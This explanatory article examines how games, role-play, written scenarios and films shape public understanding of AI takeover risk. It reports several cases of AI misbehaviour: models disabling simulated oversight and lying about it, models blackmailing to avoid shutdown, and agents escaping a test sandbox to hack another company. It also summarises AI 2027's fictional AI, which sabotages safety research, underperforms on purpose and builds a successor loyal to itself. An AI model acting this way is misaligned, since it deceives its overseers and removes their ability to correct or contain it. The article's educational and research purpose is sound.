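# How simulations, role-play and fictional scenarios affect public understanding of existential risk from AI

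## What these exercises and stories are and what they try to teach

Teachers, researchers and campaigners use simulations, role-play and fictional scenarios to explain existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) to people outside the field. In a simulation, players take the parts of ministers, company heads or an AI system and face the results of their own decisions, whereas in a written scenario or film somebody else has already decided what happens. Either way, the organiser or writer wants to convey the unfamiliar argument that people could build AI systems they cannot control. Few researchers have tested whether this works. Those who run such exercises rely heavily on their own observations and on experience with other dangers, especially nuclear war.

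### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can include a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. The wider sense is more useful for an exercise because a game can end with everyone alive and no human in charge, an outcome that players using the narrow sense would have to count as avoiding existential catastrophe.

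A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

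An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Policy documents more often use "loss of control", which is a broader term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, though according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most discussion of loss of control concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems. A facilitator who uses the phrase should make clear which meaning is intended, because a player might otherwise picture offices relying too much on chatbots, which is a different problem from takeover.

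### The argument for takeover, and where sceptics leave it

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises. In plain words, and with some help from the version that Swoboda and colleagues give, they run like this:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power (research, strategy, persuasion) and that make plans on the basis of an accurate picture of the world.
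2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look good enough to release. Part of the trouble is saying exactly what we want. King Midas got the gold he asked for and could no longer eat.
4. Some released systems do seek power. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, holds resources and keeps its aim unchanged, so a system with a harmless-sounding aim may still resist being switched off or corrected.
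5. People fail to stop this, and it grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The fourth step is usually the one newcomers find strange. Carlsmith helps explain it by drawing a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Some versions of the argument add an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster, but Carlsmith's does not depend on one.

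Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith's rough figures came to about 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The arithmetic is worth showing to an audience because two people who both think every step is more likely than not can differ more than fivefold on the conclusion. If one gives every step 80 per cent and the other gives every step 60 per cent, they end at 26 per cent and just under 5 per cent.

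Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Some experts reject the first because they think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, accepts a superintelligent system for the sake of argument but does not believe that it would fail to care about human values. Others think that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The evidence on this point is suggestive but limited. The same report describes researchers who told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and saw them disable simulated oversight mechanisms, then make false statements about it. Because the instruction all but invited this behaviour, the experiment shows that a model can do it but not how often one would do it unasked.

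The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest alternative in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that institutions therefore have many points at which to intervene. They think many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard. If they are right, the argument fails at the fifth step, even if much of the rest holds.

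Two objections do not dispute any of the six steps. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes now. The other concerns the exercises themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a rival scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think this kind of forecasting is meaningful only to people who already share the superintelligence worldview. In their view, a writer who asks them for such a scenario has already assumed part of the answer. An exercise therefore cannot represent their position fairly just by adding a sceptical character.

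### Four formats

In a crisis game, also called a tabletop exercise, players act for governments, companies or an AI and make decisions in rounds, while a facilitator works out what follows from their moves. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research institute RAND, is based on a game in which players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players in such a game start from a scenario in which the first four steps of the argument are already assumed to be true. They can learn a good deal about the fifth step, but nothing they do is evidence for or against the first four.

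A mock committee is a staged hearing, legislature or negotiation in which participants argue assigned roles and often vote. In *Are We Heading Towards a Future We Cannot Control?*, Rahmati and Shamsi have students argue before an imagined committee of the Oklahoma House of Representatives about regulating artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human abilities. The teacher assigns the roles, so a student's speech isn't evidence of what the student thinks.

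A written scenario, whether presented as forecast or fiction, follows one course that events might take. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, made with help from the team behind the scenario AI 2027, runs to about 6,000 words and opens in January 2027 with a four-way race. Other writers publish several possible futures together. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* gives each scenario two endings and includes one in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses.

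Films and novels reach far more people than any of these. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down, which is close to the fourth step above. Killer robots follow. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, explains that fiction often takes this form because it has to entertain and because a story is easier to follow when the AI has a body. He adds that the most popular works crowd out other perspectives and that nobody holds novelists to account for depicting a misleading future. The researchers interviewed in IST's *Q&A* (2026) expect a real loss of control to come gradually and then suddenly, without obvious warning signs.

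### Why organisers think a lecture is not enough

Organisers give an intellectual reason and an emotional one. The intellectual reason is that the outcome depends on several parties with conflicting aims, and it is hard for one person to work out alone how they will interact. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which both experts and novices forecast decisions in a conflict poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position, while groups that acted out the roles were much more accurate. The experiments tested how well forecasts matched what really happened, so they do not show that players come away understanding more.

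The emotional reason is that people can follow an argument and still not take it seriously. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge about its game of that name, openly lists among the game's purposes making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams and to students. This purpose calls for caution, because people can find a claim plausible without understanding it, and a good enough game could presumably make a false claim feel plausible too.

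Lectures may also change opinions more than organisers suppose. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard, with no game or role-play. Among those with little prior knowledge of the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.

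### From RAND's Cold War games to 2026

The modern form dates from the mid-1950s, when two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted numbers they could analyse, while the social scientists wanted players to feel the politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, reports that the mathematicians' game went nuclear several times. In one session the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison later described a sense of "crushing responsibility" that made bold talkers cautious in that game, and he thought that players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

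The history attributes the difference to realism and emotion. That may be right, but the two games also had different rules and players, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It does show how much a designer's choices can determine the lesson players draw.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, recommended political gaming for teaching as well as for testing strategy. The same year Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the US Army War College that the idea of grown men playing such games still raised eyebrows. The social scientists' version nonetheless spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. Scenario planning developed over the same period. Herman Kahn pioneered it at RAND in the 1960s, and Shell made it famous by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. In the 1990s RAND introduced the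 "Day After" method, which revived interest in gaming after the Cold War and which RAND now uses for AI.

Role-play about AI strategy came much later. In 2017 Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person AI futures role-play that, according to CSER, "did not end well". Intelligence Rising grew out of that session. By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants.

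By 2025 and 2026, these exercises were reaching a wider audience. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a September 2025 exercise in Warsaw in which great-power moves and food shocks repeatedly overrode the campaigns of 19 leaders of the animal movement. A group in India built a free single-player exercise on election misinformation because, as *Rehearsing the Future* explains, such exercises are usually expensive and open only to elites. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, took groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials through a crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a total in the hundreds for its own simulations. Some of this growth is in exercises that are not about AI takeover. In the European sessions, criminals misused an AI model that had no goals of its own.

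### Four outcomes that people confuse

An organiser who reports that an exercise "worked" may be referring to comprehension, engagement, attitudes or probability beliefs. Comprehension is the ability to explain correctly how the risk is supposed to arise and what is disputed about it. Engagement is interest and involvement. Avin and colleagues, for example, report that most of their players wanted to play again. Attitudes are views about what matters and what anyone should do. After the Harvard event, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Probability beliefs are estimates of how likely the risk is, and the median estimate after the same event was 70 per cent.

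Comprehension is the hardest to measure and the one organisers most easily skip, but it can be measured. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) reports on a party game about image-generating AI, played by 30 adults in groups of three. The researchers asked players to explain how such systems behave, before and after play, and scored each answer as accurate (1), no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1). The scores could therefore show whether a player's understanding had got worse, which a question about enjoyment could not.

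Suppose Ana, a school librarian, spends an evening at a crisis game. She arrives believing that there is a 40 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity, because machines will come to hate their makers. She plays a junior minister, has little to do and gets bored. In the debriefing, the guided discussion afterwards, she learns why a system without any hatred might resist being switched off. She also sees how many separate things have to go wrong, and lowers her estimate to 10 per cent. That still appals her, so she now favours compulsory safety testing, about which she previously had no opinion. Her comprehension has risen, her probability estimate has fallen, her engagement was poor and her attitude has hardened. The man next to her enjoys the game and raises his estimate from 20 per cent to 60, but still thinks that machines will hate us. A facilitator who asks only about enjoyment and worry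 will conclude that the evening worked for him but not for Ana.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

A controlled experiment provides the strongest evidence because it includes a control group of people who are measured in the same way but do not take part in the exercise. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive simulations about everyday AI problems, which did not include takeover, against two control conditions. On the topic of fairness, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.77 among people who used the simulation, from 0.39 to 0.75 in one control condition, and from 0.41 to 0.70 in the other. Most of the simulation group's gain evidently came from something other than the simulation.

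A before-and-after survey without a control group cannot detect this. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 attendees, which is enough to show that their opinions changed. But the attendees had chosen to come, Soares co-wrote the book the event was about, and the questions covered probability, confidence and priority, not whether anyone could explain the argument.

The most substantial report by facilitators is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on almost 200 hours of play over 43 games. An independent party questioned the three senior facilitators, which was a sensible precaution. Facilitators' reports are good evidence of what players do but much weaker evidence of what they learn, because facilitators also run the game and want it to succeed.

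Personal accounts by players and visitors come below this. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where, an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The article shows what a session is like, but not how often sessions go that way.

Analogies from other risks are harder to weigh as evidence. A careful experiment on a climate negotiation may deserve more trust than a loose anecdote about an AI game, but only to the extent that the two cases are alike. Players in an AI game often have to decide whether the danger is possible before they decide what to do about it, a step that players in RAND's Cold War games did not need to take with hydrogen bombs.

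## Finding out what the audience already believes

People's existing views about AI affect what they learn from an exercise. The man who sat next to Ana thought before the game that machines would come to hate us, and he still thought so afterwards because nobody had asked him about it. A crisis game assumes the first four steps of the argument, so a player who rejects one of them spends the evening managing a crisis he considers impossible. An organiser who asks in advance can address the disputed step before play begins. Organisers can't recover this information later, because people who have heard the argument will repeat parts of it whether or not they believed them before.

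An organiser learns little from knowing that an audience is worried. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies in which people confused the greenhouse effect with damage to the ozone layer. In one of them, Ann Bostrom and colleagues (1994) found that people saw climate change as a threat and wanted action, but had trouble telling which measures would help. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A person who pictures robots with guns may think that banning armed robots would solve the problem.

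### A procedure

Specialists in risk communication call a person's picture of how a danger arises a mental model. They compare the mental model of experts on the danger with the audience's, step by step, and then teach the audience where the two differ.

The organiser first sets out what specialists believe. For AI takeover, this can be a list of Carlsmith's six steps with the main objection to each. Someone who doubts the argument should check the list, because otherwise every objection will look like a mistake. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, took a similar precaution in a survey about everyday AI failures. They wrote 24 short scenarios, asked eight specialists which kind of failure each one showed, and recategorised two as a result.

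Next come open questions, in writing and before any teaching. A multiple-choice question would hand people ideas that they did not have, and so would words such as "rogue", "takeover" or "misaligned". These five questions cover most of the argument:

- What can AI do now that it could not do three years ago, and what do you expect in three more?
- Why do companies build it, and would they stop if they thought it was dangerous?
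- Could an AI system do serious harm that nobody had asked it to do? How would that come about?
- If that started to happen, who or what would stop it?
- When you think about this, what comes to mind? It might be a film, a news story or something that happened to you.

How people think AI could cause serious harm matters more than whether they think it could. Two people may both say that AI could do serious harm without being told to, one because they think it will become conscious and resent us, and the other because they think its makers trained it on the wrong goal.

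A concrete case helps people who have no ready opinion. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not affect the answers. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often missed those that began earlier, when developers collected data or decided what to release. People probably have the same gap in their understanding of AI takeover, since the third and fourth steps of the argument depend heavily on what happens in training, which users cannot see.

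The organiser then compares the answers with the steps in the argument and notes which steps each person explains correctly, leaves out, gets wrong or disputes. Telling errors from disagreements takes some care. Someone who thinks the argument depends on AI hating people has misunderstood it, but someone who thinks people will manage to keep control agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, and an organiser who tries to correct that view is campaigning rather than teaching. With a large audience, the organiser can turn the most common answers into a short questionnaire and count how many people hold each view. For a single evening, it is probably enough to include two of the questions on the registration form.

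The method comes from work on other risks. Nobody seems to have tested whether it improves an exercise about AI takeover.

### What polls add

Polls give an organiser a first guess at what an audience believes. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports this figure and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. Ten years earlier, 36 per cent of the British public believed that AI development posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

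The two figures don't show that worry has doubled, because the polls come from different countries and it takes less to be "somewhat concerned" that something could happen than to believe that the threat exists. They also don't show what people think would actually go wrong. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* covers a survey by King's College London, where Policy Institute director Bobby Duffy singled out concern about jobs, particularly entry-level ones. Two-thirds of the public in that survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Someone who expects AI to wreck the economy might well tick "very concerned" when a pollster mentions survival, without having thought about AI takeover.

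### What people have picked up from films

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal came close to asking the British public the right kind of open question. They surveyed 1,078 people online, several years before ChatGPT was released, and weighted the results to match the UK population. Before defining AI, they asked everyone who had heard of it how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent gave a plausible account of computers that think, learn or decide, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety when asked for an explanation, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

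The respondents then saw eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The idea closest to an AI takeover was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". About 44 per cent had come across it. It concerned 45 per cent and excited 7 per cent. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true, and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. More people had come across the idea that AI would make us over-reliant on machines and replace us in jobs and relationships (55 per cent), and more were concerned by it (51 per cent). The wording about computers becoming more powerful is too broad to show how many people expected a takeover, since even a chess computer is more powerful than us in one sense.

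It is harder to say whether any of this came from films. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* had the most mentions, with six, and *The Terminator* had two. Men were more likely than women to know the idea of more powerful computers (48 per cent against 39), and Cave and colleagues suggest that this may be because science fiction was for so long aimed at adolescent boys. But a simple media explanation doesn't fit another of their results well. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely than others to know the idea (39 per cent against 47), although British tabloids often print a picture of the Terminator robot beside AI news.

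Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe an experiment on the influence of films in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first and so had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion of the weapons. The order of the questions made no significant difference overall. Calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey did not matter either, as Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey. The only effect was among heavy viewers of science fiction, who opposed the weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they answered the film questions first.

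Carpenter and Young's experiment suggests that reminding the general population of killer-robot films has no significant effect on their opinions. The researchers conclude that the fiction itself has no significant effect, but the experiment does not support this, because asking people about films does not remove what they have already absorbed from them. The researchers also did not assign people to become science fiction fans, so fans may have differed from other people to begin with. An organiser can probably mention *The Terminator* to a general audience without shifting many opinions.

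The best-studied comparable case is a film about climate change. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and causes a sudden ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed representative samples of Americans a week before the release and again four weeks later, with extra filmgoers in the second sample. In a later essay about the study, he reports that 83 per cent of those who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. Filmgoers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age. He controlled for politics and demographics, and concluded that a film can have social impact "at scale".

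That conclusion seems too strong. About a tenth of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have moved national opinion by roughly one point. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to see it. Big Think notes that very few Republicans went to see *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's film attacking the Bush administration. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this kind of self-selection.

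Researchers in Britain and Germany avoided this problem by questioning the same people before and after the film. Lowe and colleagues surveyed 301 filmgoers in Norwich, whose average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, surveyed 1,118 people in six German cities and had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. Instead, the share who called it "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 per cent. Most of those who changed their minds moved only to "rather probable", so the total who chose either answer fell only from 91 to 89 per cent.

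Reusswig and colleagues speculate that viewers had expected slow warming, saw an ice age instead, and became less sure that climate change would happen if this was what it meant. One Norwich filmgoer complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Neither study had a control group, and both questioned people as they left the cinema, so the reactions they recorded may not have lasted. Organisers of AI exercises should still look out for this pattern. People who have watched killer robots on screen may arrive both uneasy about AI and inclined to dismiss any argument that reminds them of the film.

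### How false facts get in

Only 10 per cent of the German filmgoers said they had learned nothing new from the film. When the others gave examples of what they had learned, 19 per cent of the answers were about how ocean currents affect the climate, which is real science. Another 15 per cent were about sudden cold or a coming ice age, which Reusswig and colleagues rate as very improbable or false.

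To study whether readers pick up false beliefs from fiction, psychologists give people stories that contain false statements about the world and then test their general knowledge. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways to protect readers. Neither warning them about errors in the stories nor simplifying the prose to an American sixth-grade level helped, though simpler prose should have left readers more attention for checking. Readers did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but they still picked up some errors. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013), they later repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had spotted.

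It is less clear whether such beliefs fade. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on readers tested straight away and a larger one on those tested two weeks later. Readers felt less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter infer that readers had incorporated the claims into what they knew about the world, and attribute the effect to transportation, or absorption in the story. With so few participants, the study is better evidence that beliefs last than that they grow. Emotions may fade, however. A month after the film, one of the Norwich filmgoers said that "the feelings fade don't they".

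These experiments used claims that readers could check. Nobody can look up whether a future AI system will resist being switched off, so the results may not apply to the most important beliefs about AI risk. They do suggest that a one-sentence warning before a film clip is not enough, and that a facilitator should stop the clip at each error and point it out.

A film can also give people a clearer idea of a technology. In an experiment by Appel and co-authors, people who watched a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of humanoids than people who watched a different film. But a clear idea can be wrong, as the example of the man next to Ana shows.

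### What one instructor heard from students in 2026

The most detailed recent account of what young people think about AI risk comes from an instructor at an American public university, who writes as dvd on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about AI. It draws on global politics courses in the spring and summer of 2026 and on a day-long workshop for a student organisation. Everyone in the courses submitted written comments before class, and those who wanted to then joined a discussion. Nearly all of these students were non-technical, but they had almost finished a project with the coding agent Claude Code, and they had done readings and heard lectures on AI risk. The account therefore shows which beliefs students still held after some teaching.

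Many of the students did not accept the first step of the argument, that AI had been improving quickly. Chatbots had helped with their schoolwork for about three years and seemed to them a mature product that got a new version every so often, like the iPhone. This is wrong, and the instructor worked hard to change their minds. Trying out GPT-2, a model from 2019, helped a little. Learning the history of AI made things worse, since students asked why a technology that was superhuman at chess before they were born had achieved so little since. Claude Code left them with the impression that building software had always been easy. One commenter's explanation, which is likely right, is that a chatbot that did your homework well in 2023 and still does in 2026 seems unchanged if you never gave it anything harder. When the instructor asked whether AI would be able to do a specific thing by a specific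 year, students often made fairly bold predictions but then denied that this was fast.

They were still pessimistic. Many raised a hand when the instructor asked whether they personally expected to starve because of AI's effect on the economy. They wanted to pause deployment so that people would have time to adjust their careers, but they were happy for companies to keep training better models in the meantime. Most campaigners on existential risk propose nearly the reverse.

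The students also had an answer to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything, including people, to do it. They said that a system clever enough to extract the iron from your blood would be clever enough to know that you had not asked for that. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people meant without aiming to do it, just as an employee can know what the boss wants and want something else. But the students thought that AI wants nothing, and they rejected even the idea that it might act as if it had goals. In their view, it sits idle until somebody types a prompt, and it stops when told to. A facilitator would do better to point out that Carlsmith's fourth step does not require a machine to start anything by itself. A user's prompt can supply the aim, and the trouble lies in what the system then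 does to achieve it.

The students thought "rogue AI" was another name for a defective product. To them, a company that talked about rogue AI was like a carmaker that sold cars with bad brakes and then complained about "rogue cars". They suspected that such talk helped companies escape legal liability and distracted from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. They also doubted that anyone would build something they sincerely expected to kill everybody. As the instructor says in the comments, the complaint about defective products is a moral one and does not settle what AI systems can do. A facilitator can agree that the maker is responsible and then ask what happens if nobody can recall the product.

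The instructor of the summer course also described a real event. *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing about it on 30 September. None of the students had heard of the incident, and they were unmoved by it. They said that OpenAI had told a model to do some hacking and the model had done it.

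The students' reaction is understandable. The model was taking a hacking test, and it attacked Hugging Face because it expected to find the answers there. Specialists were alarmed that it had left the environment meant to contain it, but people who do not know what a sandbox is will not see why that matters. dvd spent little time on the incident and admits to having perhaps explained it badly. The students were more interested in the tests in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and dvd thinks they would also have taken the incident more seriously if the model had broken out during a physics exam. They were used to news stories linking chatbots to suicides, and a break-in that did no serious damage seemed minor by comparison. An organiser who uses a real incident should therefore be able to state in one sentence which limit the system overstepped, and should check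 that the audience has understood it.

Written scenarios can meet the same resistance. A commenter who had also taught undergraduates at a state school assigned both AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and reported that many students found AI 2027 "kind of sci-fi and unbelievable". The arguments for existential risk convinced some of the students but left many sceptical. A recent graduate who replied recognised several of the attitudes the instructor described, but was surprised that anyone could have missed the progress in AI.

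All this comes from one university and one teacher, who merged the discussions into a rough consensus and gives almost no counts. The teacher's view of AI as a matter of national security probably influenced what students said, and knowing that the teacher marks their exams may have influenced them too. The account is good evidence that these objections exist and of the reasoning behind them, which is what an organiser needs when writing questions, but it doesn't show how common they are, even among American students. It also doesn't contradict the Quinnipiac poll, because a student who thinks rogue AI is science fiction but expects to starve because of AI could honestly have told the pollster that AI might threaten human survival.

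## Writing a takeover scenario

AI 2027 is probably one of the most widely read written accounts of an AI takeover, though some of the undergraduates who read it found it too much like science fiction to believe. Its authors have described in detail how they made it and what they now think they got wrong, which can help anyone writing a scenario for a class or a campaign.

### How the authors built AI 2027

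The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, left OpenAI's governance team because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario about the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents *AI 2027* as its promised sequel. By the authors' own account the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but it did predict American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

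The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. While writing, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises (the project also has a game based on the scenario) and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft, describes the process in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026). He says Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

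Lifland says a vague scenario is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people something to disagree with. The authors therefore made themselves choose specifics, even where they were guessing. To decide what goals their AI would have, they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month of something extraordinary. In any given month, probably nothing extraordinary will happen, but over five years the chance of at least one such event is about 84 per cent. Lifland thinks that AI 2027 should have included more strange events, although critics would then have attacked each of them as far-fetched.

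When the work began, Kokotajlo thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. By the time of publication, he had moved that date to 2028. The authors kept 2027 in the title partly because moving the whole story would have taken a great deal of rewriting, and partly because they all still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

### What happens in the story

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI's help. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027, and from then on a Chinese rival stays close behind. By March OpenBrain has an AI that writes software better than the best human programmer. By September it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's progress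 every week.

So far the story has covered the first two of Carlsmith's steps, in which powerful systems become possible and companies have reasons to build them. The third step comes when OpenBrain trains Agent-4. The training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of it rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions the graders can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. The trained Agent-4 is keen on AI research and treats the company's rules as a chief executive might treat red tape.

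In the fourth step, Agent-4 quietly sabotages research that might expose it. The researchers find out when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies do better on some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company managers has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is two months behind.

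The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. Robot factories spread through 2028 and 2029. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, negotiate a treaty that appears to end the arms race but actually divides the future between them. In mid-2030 the AI they jointly designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It succeeds in aligning its system but has too little time to be sure of this, and the system then makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese one.

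The committee scene is probably the most useful part for teaching. People new to the subject often ask why nobody would switch the AI off, and the scene shows how that could happen without anyone being stupid. The killing is much less important to the argument. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50 per cent, and he says that in the scenario humanity has already passed the point of no return by the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. If the story had ended there, it would still have described an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense.

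### Readers, critics and a moving date

About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Lifland says the response was around the top tenth of what he had thought possible. It was mostly favourable, even from some people who disagreed.

The most detailed criticism came from a blogger called titotal, who went through the forecasting model behind the date. The model extrapolates the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times therefore add up to ten times the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10), at which point the task length becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes four months, AI in this version can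 do tasks of any length within 40 months, almost regardless of what it could do at the start. titotal objected that the forecast depended on this strong assumption when it should have depended on evidence.

Lifland accepts some of titotal's technical points, and the authors changed the model. According to a note they added to the website in July 2025, their corrections pushed the median back by a year and a half. Lifland rejects titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. Other critics wrote rival forecasts, which the authors had invited and offered prizes for. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote.

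The title *AI 2027* caused most of the misunderstanding. Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction, and when the authors revised their dates, newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors. Several newspapers compared the authors' old most likely year with their new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. A person can think 2027 is the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen after 2028.

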